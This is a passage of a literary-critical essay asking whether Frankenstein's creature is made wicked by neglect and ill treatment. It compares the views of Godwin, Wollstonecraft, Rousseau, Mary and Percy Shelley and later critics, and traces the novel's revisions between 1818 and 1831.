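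The creature does not fit Wollstonecraft's account neatly. It has native vigour, having taught itself to speak and read by spying on a family, so she might excuse it less readily than she would a girl brought up to please. But it has had only months to form habits that she thinks take people years to acquire, and nobody has helped it to examine them.

### Parents who neglect their duty

Wollstonecraft gives a better account than Godwin of what Victor owes the creature, since Godwin's philosophy gives him no special duty to it merely for having made it. In chapter XI of the *Vindication*, "Duty to Parents", Wollstonecraft says that parents and children have duties to each other by nature. A parent who looks after a helpless infant has a right to the same attention in old age, but a parent who neglects this duty forfeits the right. Victor expects gratitude before he has cared for the creature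 at all. While he is still assembling the body, he imagines a new species blessing him, and thinks that "no father could claim the gratitude of his child so completely" as he will.

In the same chapter, Wollstonecraft writes that much of "the misery that wanders, in hideous forms around the world" comes from "the negligence of parents", a description that could almost fit the creature. She adds that these parents are the ones who insist most on their natural right to obedience. She mainly criticizes parents who demand blind submission, which she thinks leaves children either cringing or overbearing.

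Wollstonecraft wrote more about neglect in *The Wrongs of Woman*, the unfinished novel that Mary Shelley knew by the autumn of 1814. Jemima, a keeper in a private madhouse, tells her life story to Maria, an inmate whose husband had her locked up. Jemima's mother, a servant, died soon after the birth. Her father left her with the cheapest nurse he could find and later made her a drudge in his own house. An employer raped her, and his wife threw her out when she became pregnant. She begged, stole and worked as a prostitute. To secure a home for herself, she once persuaded a man to turn out a girl pregnant by him, and the girl drowned herself. Jemima traces most of her misery to growing up without a mother's affection.

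Jemima closely resembles the creature. Both are outcasts who describe their suffering at length to someone better off, and both admit that they have destroyed an innocent person. But Maria responds to Jemima with sympathy and promises to help her, and Jemima, who had thought she hated everyone, helps Maria escape. The creature asks Victor for a similar chance. Jemima's recovery seems to come mostly from kindness rather than reason, although a man who once kept her as his mistress had encouraged her to read and think.

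### Wollstonecraft against Rousseau

Wollstonecraft shared Rousseau's disgust with rank and luxury, but she thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In chapter I of the *Vindication*, she says that he mistook the remains of barbarism for the effects of civilisation. In her view, he saw talent serving bad ends but did not trace this to arbitrary power and hereditary rank. If he had, she argues, he would have looked forward to a better society instead of back to the state of nature.

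Her other objection is religious. Rousseau wanted to clear God of blame for evil, so he blamed human beings for it. Wollstonecraft replies that God knew what he was making and that nothing could have gone wrong without his permission. She thinks God gave people passions so that they would develop reason by struggling with them, and that present evil will lead to future good. She also says that no virtue ever took root in the state of nature. Rousseau had said nearly the same, though he made an exception for pity. They disagree about whether innocence without virtue is worth having. A reader who does not share her faith in providence may find Rousseau's doubts about progress hard to dismiss.

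In a passage that O'Rourke quotes, she also argues that people must naturally form pairs because human infants are helpless for so long. Rousseau had already responded to Locke's version of this argument. He says that a lasting union may be useful to children without being natural, and that Locke never explains why a man would stay with a woman through the nine months before the birth. Neither of them could test his view, and Rousseau admits that testing one of Locke's premises would require experiments that nobody could make.

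Wollstonecraft is more convincing on the education of girls. In *Emile*, Rousseau gives the boy a future wife, Sophie, and argues that because women are weaker they were formed to please men and obey them. He observes that girls love dolls and dress, and concludes that their education should follow this taste. Wollstonecraft replies that adults make girls sit still with dolls and then treat the resulting habit as "an undoubted indication of nature". When Rousseau says that girls play to excess, she blames the restraint placed on them, comparing it to the way a bent bow springs back when released. She compares women who seem to enjoy dependence to spaniels, whose drooping ears supposedly began as a sign of fear and came to be considered beautiful.

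Rousseau had accused earlier philosophers of describing social man when they meant to describe natural man. Wollstonecraft finds him making the same mistake about women. She says that he was right to hold that a man's virtue must come from his own reason, and that she is only extending the principle to women. He also wanted girls to learn early to put up with injustice from their husbands. She thinks this would ruin them, since anyone who "patiently endures injustice, and silently bears insults, will soon become unjust". The creature gives a very similar explanation of how it changed.

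### Mary Shelley's essay on Rousseau

Mary Shelley wrote her essay on Rousseau in 1838, about twenty years after *Frankenstein*, for an encyclopedia of French authors published in 1839. By then three of her four children had died, two of them after the novel appeared. The essay shows her later view of Rousseau, which may differ from the one she held at nineteen.

She admires Rousseau's eloquence but says that "nothing can be more unnatural than his natural man", because this man leaves a woman as soon as he has satisfied himself and lets her bear and bring up the child alone. She argues that in every society, however rough, men have protected women and fed their children, and the better men have loved them. She suspects that Rousseau left affection out of his picture because he had abandoned his own children. She may be right about his motive, but that does not show that he was wrong about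 the state of nature. O'Rourke, who quotes the essay at length, notes that she brings up natural man while discussing an earlier discourse of Rousseau's, apparently by mistake.

Mary Shelley severely criticizes Rousseau for abandoning his children. Few children survived the Foundling Hospital, she says, and those who did went through life "brutified" or weighed down by the lack of "the commonest right of humanity, a parent's care". O'Rourke connects these passages with the creature's complaint that Adam had a creator to look after him and it had none. The similarity is clear, but by then she may have been interpreting Rousseau in light of her own novel.

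She also explains why he did it. He was poor and had heard young men of rank boast of using the hospital, so he failed in his duty "through the force of example and circumstances". This applies the circumstances thesis to a neglectful father. But she does not think his circumstances excuse him, and she calls what he did a crime. If she had judged Victor the same way, his good intentions and his horror at the creature's looks would have explained his desertion without excusing it. The creature could then hardly have used its own misery to excuse the murders.

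She is less consistent about whether fathers love their children by nature. She says that they do when she argues against Rousseau's idea of natural man, but his decision to give up his own children leads her to conclude that "a father is not to be trusted for natural instincts towards his offspring". The children's mother, Thérèse Levasseur, had wept and had to be talked into it.

Wollstonecraft and Mary Shelley both condemn parents who neglect their children, but they differ on what is most distinctive in human beings. Wollstonecraft thinks it is reason, which raises us above the animals, while Shelley writes that "the most characteristic part of man's nature is his affections". O'Rourke thinks this leaves Shelley closer to Rousseau than her mother was, because affection, unlike reason, can grow out of the pity that natural man already feels. He may overstate the difference. Wollstonecraft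 says that the affections are capricious when they "merely reside in the heart", but she also says that true parental love comes from sympathy and reason together. Still, the difference matters for the creature, which learns to reason on its own from three books and a family's conversation, but tells Victor that it lacks someone to love it.

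## How the novel tests the claim

Percy Shelley made a strong case for the creature in a review of his wife's novel, written in 1817 but not published until 1832. He wrote of its anonymous author as a man who seemed to have studied Godwin. He argues that the creature's crimes "flow inevitably from certain causes fully adequate to their production", rather than from some inexplicable bent towards evil. He takes the book's moral to be "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." Because the creature is a social being, he says, people who answer its affection with scorn and shut it out leave it only malevolence and selfishness. He thinks society often does the same to people who might have been its benefactors.

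Percy Shelley says it was "impossible" for people to have treated the creature any better. If so, nobody in the story could have acted on the novel's moral. Godwin could reply that readers still can, because learning what scorn does gives them a motive to behave differently, though that would not help the creature. Shelley also doesn't quite decide between Godwin and Rousseau. He refers to the creature's "original goodness" but says that its first impressions formed its affectionate mind, which would mean the goodness was acquired very early rather than inborn.

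### Whether the creature was good at first

The earliest evidence comes from Victor. In the 1818 text, he says that the creature came to his bed on the night it woke, grinned, made some inarticulate sounds and stretched out a hand, "seemingly to detain me". A follower of Rousseau could read this as a newborn looking for company. Godwin might compare it to a baby closing its fingers on whatever touches them, before it means anything by doing so. The creature never mentions the moment in its own story.

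The creature says that when it woke in the forest, cold and in the dark, it was "half-frightened as it were instinctively". Godwin thought fear had to come from experience, so this is slight evidence against him, though the creature is interpreting its feelings long afterwards. But it was afraid for itself, and it reports no pity for anyone until it has watched the De Laceys for some time.

O'Rourke quotes the critic Paul Cantor's outline of a "fairly simple" reading, in which the creature begins as natural man and civilization corrupts it. Cantor supports this reading with the creature's few wants and its diet of acorns and berries, but he thinks it is too simple, because in the state of nature everyone lives in much the same condition and nobody stands out. He compares the creature instead to people Rousseau discusses, whom Europeans had brought back from distant countries. They could ignore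 what Europe thought of them and go home to their equals, but the creature has no equals and has to take its idea of itself from people who find it hideous.

Weissman (1976), in *A Reading of Frankenstein as the Complaint of a Political Wife*, holds that natural man is "neither good nor bad". In her reading, the creature starts with self-preservation and pity, learns family affection by watching the De Laceys, and discovers the social virtues in Plutarch. This reading seems closest to the text. When the creature first read about virtue and vice, it applied the words "to pleasure and pain alone", much as Hartley would have expected. Its claim to have been "benevolent and good" would then be true of its winter beside the cottage but not of its first weeks in the forest.

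Weissman is less convincing on what happens next. She points out that in Rousseau people became vicious slowly, as they divided their labour and separated into ranks, whereas the creature changes abruptly. She concludes that the creature stops being natural man at this point and comes to stand for the idea of natural man, which turned destructive in the French Revolution. But the abrupt change doesn't require this reading, since one ill-treated individual can surely change faster than a species.

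### Whether ill treatment was enough

Millhauser (1946), in *The Noble Savage in Mary Shelley's Frankenstein*, also finds the change too sudden. He attributes it to "two violent rebuffs" and to the creature's rigidly logical temperament. He undercounts the rebuffs, since villagers stone the creature, Felix beats it and a countryman shoots it, all before it meets William. Percy Shelley is more accurate when he says that the creature's goodness turned "gradually" into a desire for revenge. Millhauser's point about temperament is harder to answer, because the creature infers from a few cruel people that it should make war on all people, and someone with a different temperament might not have.

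Justine Moritz, for one, suffers a good deal and never becomes cruel. Her mother cannot endure her, and treats her badly after Justine's father dies. Years later her mother calls her home and accuses her of causing the deaths of her brothers and sister. A court then condemns Justine for a murder she did not commit, and her confessor threatens her with hell until, she says, "I almost began to think that I was the monster". On the day before her execution, she comforts Elizabeth.

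Godwin would reply that no two histories are equal, and Justine's clearly differs from the creature's. She was her father's favourite. Madame Frankenstein took her in when she was twelve, educated her, and set an example that she imitated even in her way of speaking. Justine is pretty, and most of the household loves her. In prison she says that other people's affection "removes more than half my misfortune", and the creature has never had any such affection. Ill treatment also affects what Justine does, because the confessor bullies her into a false confession that weighs on her more than all her other sins. Even Elizabeth, facing her friend's execution, calls the world hateful and speaks of "the visages of men which I abhor". She recovers, but unlike the creature she has a family to go home to.

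Victor is the opposite case, because his parents adored him and he still abandons the creature and keeps silent while Justine dies. Percy Shelley's moral is only about people whom others treat badly, so Victor's conduct does not contradict it. A Godwinian could also point to small accidents in Victor's education. In the 1818 text, his father calls a book by Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic, "sad trash" without explaining why, and Victor thinks an explanation might have saved him.

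Victor's history, however, casts doubt on the creature's promise to be virtuous once it is happy. About eighteen months after he made the creature, Victor spends a fortnight walking in the country with Clerval. He says that a selfish pursuit had "cramped and narrowed" him until his friend's gentleness "warmed and opened" his senses. Affection makes him as happy as he was in boyhood, which is what the creature hopes affection will do for it, but it never occurs to Victor to ask what became of the creature he left behind.

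### The creature's body

Godwin thought that the causes that awaken a mind act on graceful and deformed people alike. The creature partly supports this view, because it becomes a quick and eloquent thinker in a hideous body. But its body determines how almost everyone treats it, and Godwin himself held that such treatment forms character. The body is therefore one of the creature's circumstances, and the only one it can never escape. Victor is responsible for that body. He made the creature about eight feet tall because small parts slowed him down, without considering how it would live at that size. After reading Victor's journal, the creature asks, "Why did you form a monster so hideous that even you turned from me".

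The visit to old De Lacey is the closest the novel comes to a controlled experiment. De Lacey, who is blind, is kind to the creature when he hears it speak, but his son Felix attacks it on sight. On the glacier the creature tries to repeat De Lacey's response by putting its hands over Victor's eyes, telling him, "Still thou canst listen to me". Victor flings the hands away but goes on to listen. In the hut he pities the creature while it talks and feels horror again when he looks at it. O'Rourke notes that David Marshall reads the whole novel as "a parable about the future of sympathy", which suits these scenes well.

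Weissman thinks the creature's ugliness is the hardest thing for a political reading to explain. If it had looked normal, people would presumably have accepted it and it would have stayed virtuous, but she finds no sign that Mary Shelley thought they could overcome their horror. Millhauser argues that Felix strikes the creature out of ignorance and natural terror, not because society is unjust, so everything it has learned about rank and property is irrelevant to its fate.

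Godwin would deny that people's horror at the creature is natural, as he denied that babies are born afraid of a frown. The creature relies on the same idea when it seizes William, whose scream seems to count against it. But William also thinks this "ogre" wants to eat him, so he must have heard stories like those the nursemaid tells in Locke. The creature is terrified by its own reflection too, but only after it has spent time admiring the De Laceys' faces. Everyone in the book who sees the creature already has some idea of how a person should look.

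*We Shall Be Monsters*, an essay for *Frankenstein*'s bicentenary, uses as its epigraph Aristotle's remark that someone altogether ugly, or solitary and childless, cannot really be happy. The creature is all of these things. If Aristotle was right, kindness alone would not make the creature happy, and it says it can be good only if it is happy.

### The companion Victor destroys

This is why the creature insists that its companion must be as deformed as itself. Cantor suggests that such a companion would, in effect, deny the creature's ugliness by sharing it. The creature uses Godwin's vocabulary when it predicts that its virtues "will necessarily arise" with her.

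Some evidence in the novel supports the claim. On the road to Geneva, before any of the murders, a spring day revived the creature's gentler feelings and it "dared to be happy". Soon afterwards it saved the drowning girl. From the time Victor promised to make the companion until he broke his word, the creature killed nobody. Hope may have been enough to restrain it, but it may also have calculated that another murder would end the bargain.

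Victor gives several reasons for tearing the second body apart. The female might be far more malignant than her mate and enjoy murder for its own sake. She might refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. The two might hate each other, or she might prefer human beauty and desert him, leaving him angrier than before. If they had children, a "race of devils" might endanger mankind, and Victor asks whether he has any right to risk that to protect his own family.

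In fearing that the female creature would enjoy murder, Victor assumes that a being can be evil by nature, which the creature denies. His other reasons do not depend on that assumption. She could not have consented to exile in South America, and she would have had the same complaint against Victor that the creature has. The circumstances thesis also gives grounds for worry, since her only companion would have been a lonely murderer. Cantor thinks Victor may well be right about the danger, but notes how quickly Victor moves from a definite threat to his friends to a vaguer one to the human race. Victor can find out who is right only by finishing her, and if the creature is wrong, he cannot undo the result.

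### Who is to blame

The creature wants something from Victor when it tells him its story, and Victor later warns Walton not to trust its eloquence. But the story reaches the reader only through Victor, who repeats it to Walton and then corrects Walton's notes, mainly to make his conversations with the creature more lively. Victor had good reason to weaken the creature's plea, but apparently did not. Walton has also seen letters between Felix and Safie, which confirm that the family existed, though not that the creature was kind to them.

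O'Rourke finds a model for the creature's excuses in Rousseau's *Confessions*. As a young servant, Rousseau stole a ribbon, and when his employers found it he said that a maid called Marion had given it to him. His excuses are that her name happened to be in his thoughts, and that he had meant to give her the ribbon, so he accused her out of a kind of love. O'Rourke finds the first excuse in the creature's account of killing William, who dies "in a moment" when the creature only meant to silence him. He finds the second in the creature's reasons for planting the portrait on Justine. Since she would never love it, the creature reasons, she should suffer for the murder: "The crime had its source in her: be hers the punishment!"

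O'Rourke thinks this undermines both Rousseau's and the creature's claims to have stayed good at heart while doing wrong. However, the line about Justine appears only in the 1831 text. In the 1818 text, the creature thinks of her as one of those whose smiles are for everyone else, and says Felix's lessons and human law taught it how to do mischief. In both versions, though, the creature misuses the circumstances thesis in the same way. Justine's beauty may be one cause of what the creature does to her, but that does not make any of it her fault. For Victor to be at fault for the creature's misery, he must have done more than cause it, and the creature's case against him therefore also depends on his duty to look after it, which Justine did not share.

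Victor resembles Rousseau as well. Neither confesses in time to save the woman, and remorse torments both of them afterwards. Victor even says that Justine's tortures did not equal his own. Rousseau is sure he would have confessed if someone had spoken to him gently, and in the 1831 edition, Victor says the judges' cold answers silenced him. O'Rourke concedes that Victor could hardly have saved Justine by telling such an incredible story. Mellor (1988), in *Promethean Politics*, also reads Victor's "failure to mother his child" politically, since a father who neglects his children resembles a ruler who puts his own interests before his people's.

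The creature's last speech is harder to dismiss as pleading, because Victor is dead and the creature has nothing left to ask for. In the 1818 text, it tells Walton that it was "the slave, not the master of an impulse" that it detested, which is a fair description of Godwin's doctrine of necessity. A consistent Godwinian would say no more than that, and would regret the murders as one regrets a stranger's. But the creature also tells Walton that he cannot hate it as much as it hates itself. Godwin would have called this self-hatred a mistake, though someone who shares Rousseau's view of pity might call it the best sign that the creature's goodness had survived.

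Walton doubts the creature's remorse over Victor's death. He compares the creature to a man who throws a torch among buildings and then sits in the ruins lamenting, and says it is only sorry that its victim has escaped. Weissman complains that Mary Shelley does nothing to prepare for the change of heart. The creature says it pitied Victor earlier, after killing Clerval, until it learned that he still hoped to be happy with Elizabeth, but nothing else in the novel confirms this.

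### Whether the novel takes the creature's side

Millhauser doubts that Mary Shelley meant the theme of natural goodness to matter much. He calls it an afterthought that she picked up from the radical talk around her when she had to explain how a full-grown being could know nothing, and dropped when it got in the way of the horror. He says an inborn moral flaw would have served the plot as well. That is less true of the second half, where Victor agrees to make a companion because the creature persuades him that it was once good and that he owes it some happiness. A monster that was evil from the start would have had to rely on threats, and readers would have had little to regret when Victor destroyed the companion.

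O'Rourke agrees with the critic Lee Sterrenburg that Mary Shelley went beyond both the radical and the conservative accounts of evil. Godwin blamed institutions. Edmund Burke, the politician who led the attack on the French Revolution in print, blamed the philosophers and rebels who wanted to pull institutions down, and wrote of the Revolution as a spectre risen from the tomb. Wollstonecraft, in her history of the Revolution, granted that some of the rebels were monsters but held that despotism had made them so. Sterrenburg finds both traditions in the creature, which comes from the grave like Burke's spectre but argues like a radical philosopher, while Victor, the man of science, raves at it. Since Victor, the creature and Walton explain events differently, Sterrenburg thinks readers must compare their stories and can no longer be sure where the evil began.

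That is true of the book's form, but Sterrenburg also says that the creature learned to be a rebel and does not deserve the name Victor gives it. In saying this, Sterrenburg concedes most of what Percy Shelley claimed.

### Fate in the 1831 text

Mary Shelley's revisions make the question harder. Mellor (1988), in *Revising Frankenstein*, argues that Victor has real choices in the 1818 text, where he could have given up his research, looked after the creature or protected Elizabeth, but is at the mercy of fate in the 1831 text. Mellor connects the change with the deaths of Mary Shelley's husband and two more of her children, and quotes an 1827 letter in which she says she feels "the power of Destiny" pressing on her more every day. *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831* (2018) points out that she was revising an 1823 edition that already differed from the first, so some of the new wording may be older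 than 1831.

The best-known addition concerns a time in Victor's youth when he lost interest in alchemy and took up mathematics. In the 1831 text of *Frankenstein*, he attributes this to a guardian angel's last attempt to save him, which failed because "Destiny was too potent". His father is less at fault for his careless remark about Agrippa, since he now knows no science. Mellor adds that Victor's great error is now making the creature rather than failing to love it. Victor even calls it an image with "the mockery of a soul still more monstrous", which hints that it was evil from the beginning.

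All this can naturally be read as Victor's self-deception. Mellor replies that the women talk the same way, but her examples are weak. Elizabeth says that immutable laws govern the mountains and her family's contented hearts, and Justine speaks of submitting to the will of heaven, as many condemned Christians might. It is also doubtful that the first edition shows Victor to be free. Percy Shelley found necessity in that version, and a story can show a man hesitating without showing that he could have done otherwise.

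Destiny differs from Godwin's necessity. For Godwin, a change in Victor's circumstances would have changed what he did. In the 1831 edition, destiny ruins him even after his interests have changed for the better. But Mary Shelley did not apply the idea consistently. In the same passage Victor marvels at the "slight ligaments" that bind people to prosperity or ruin, which is close to Godwin's view that small impressions shape a life. And in a new account of his childhood, which O'Rourke quotes, he says that it was in his parents' hands to direct him "to happiness or misery, according as they fulfilled their duties towards me", words the creature could have used against Victor.
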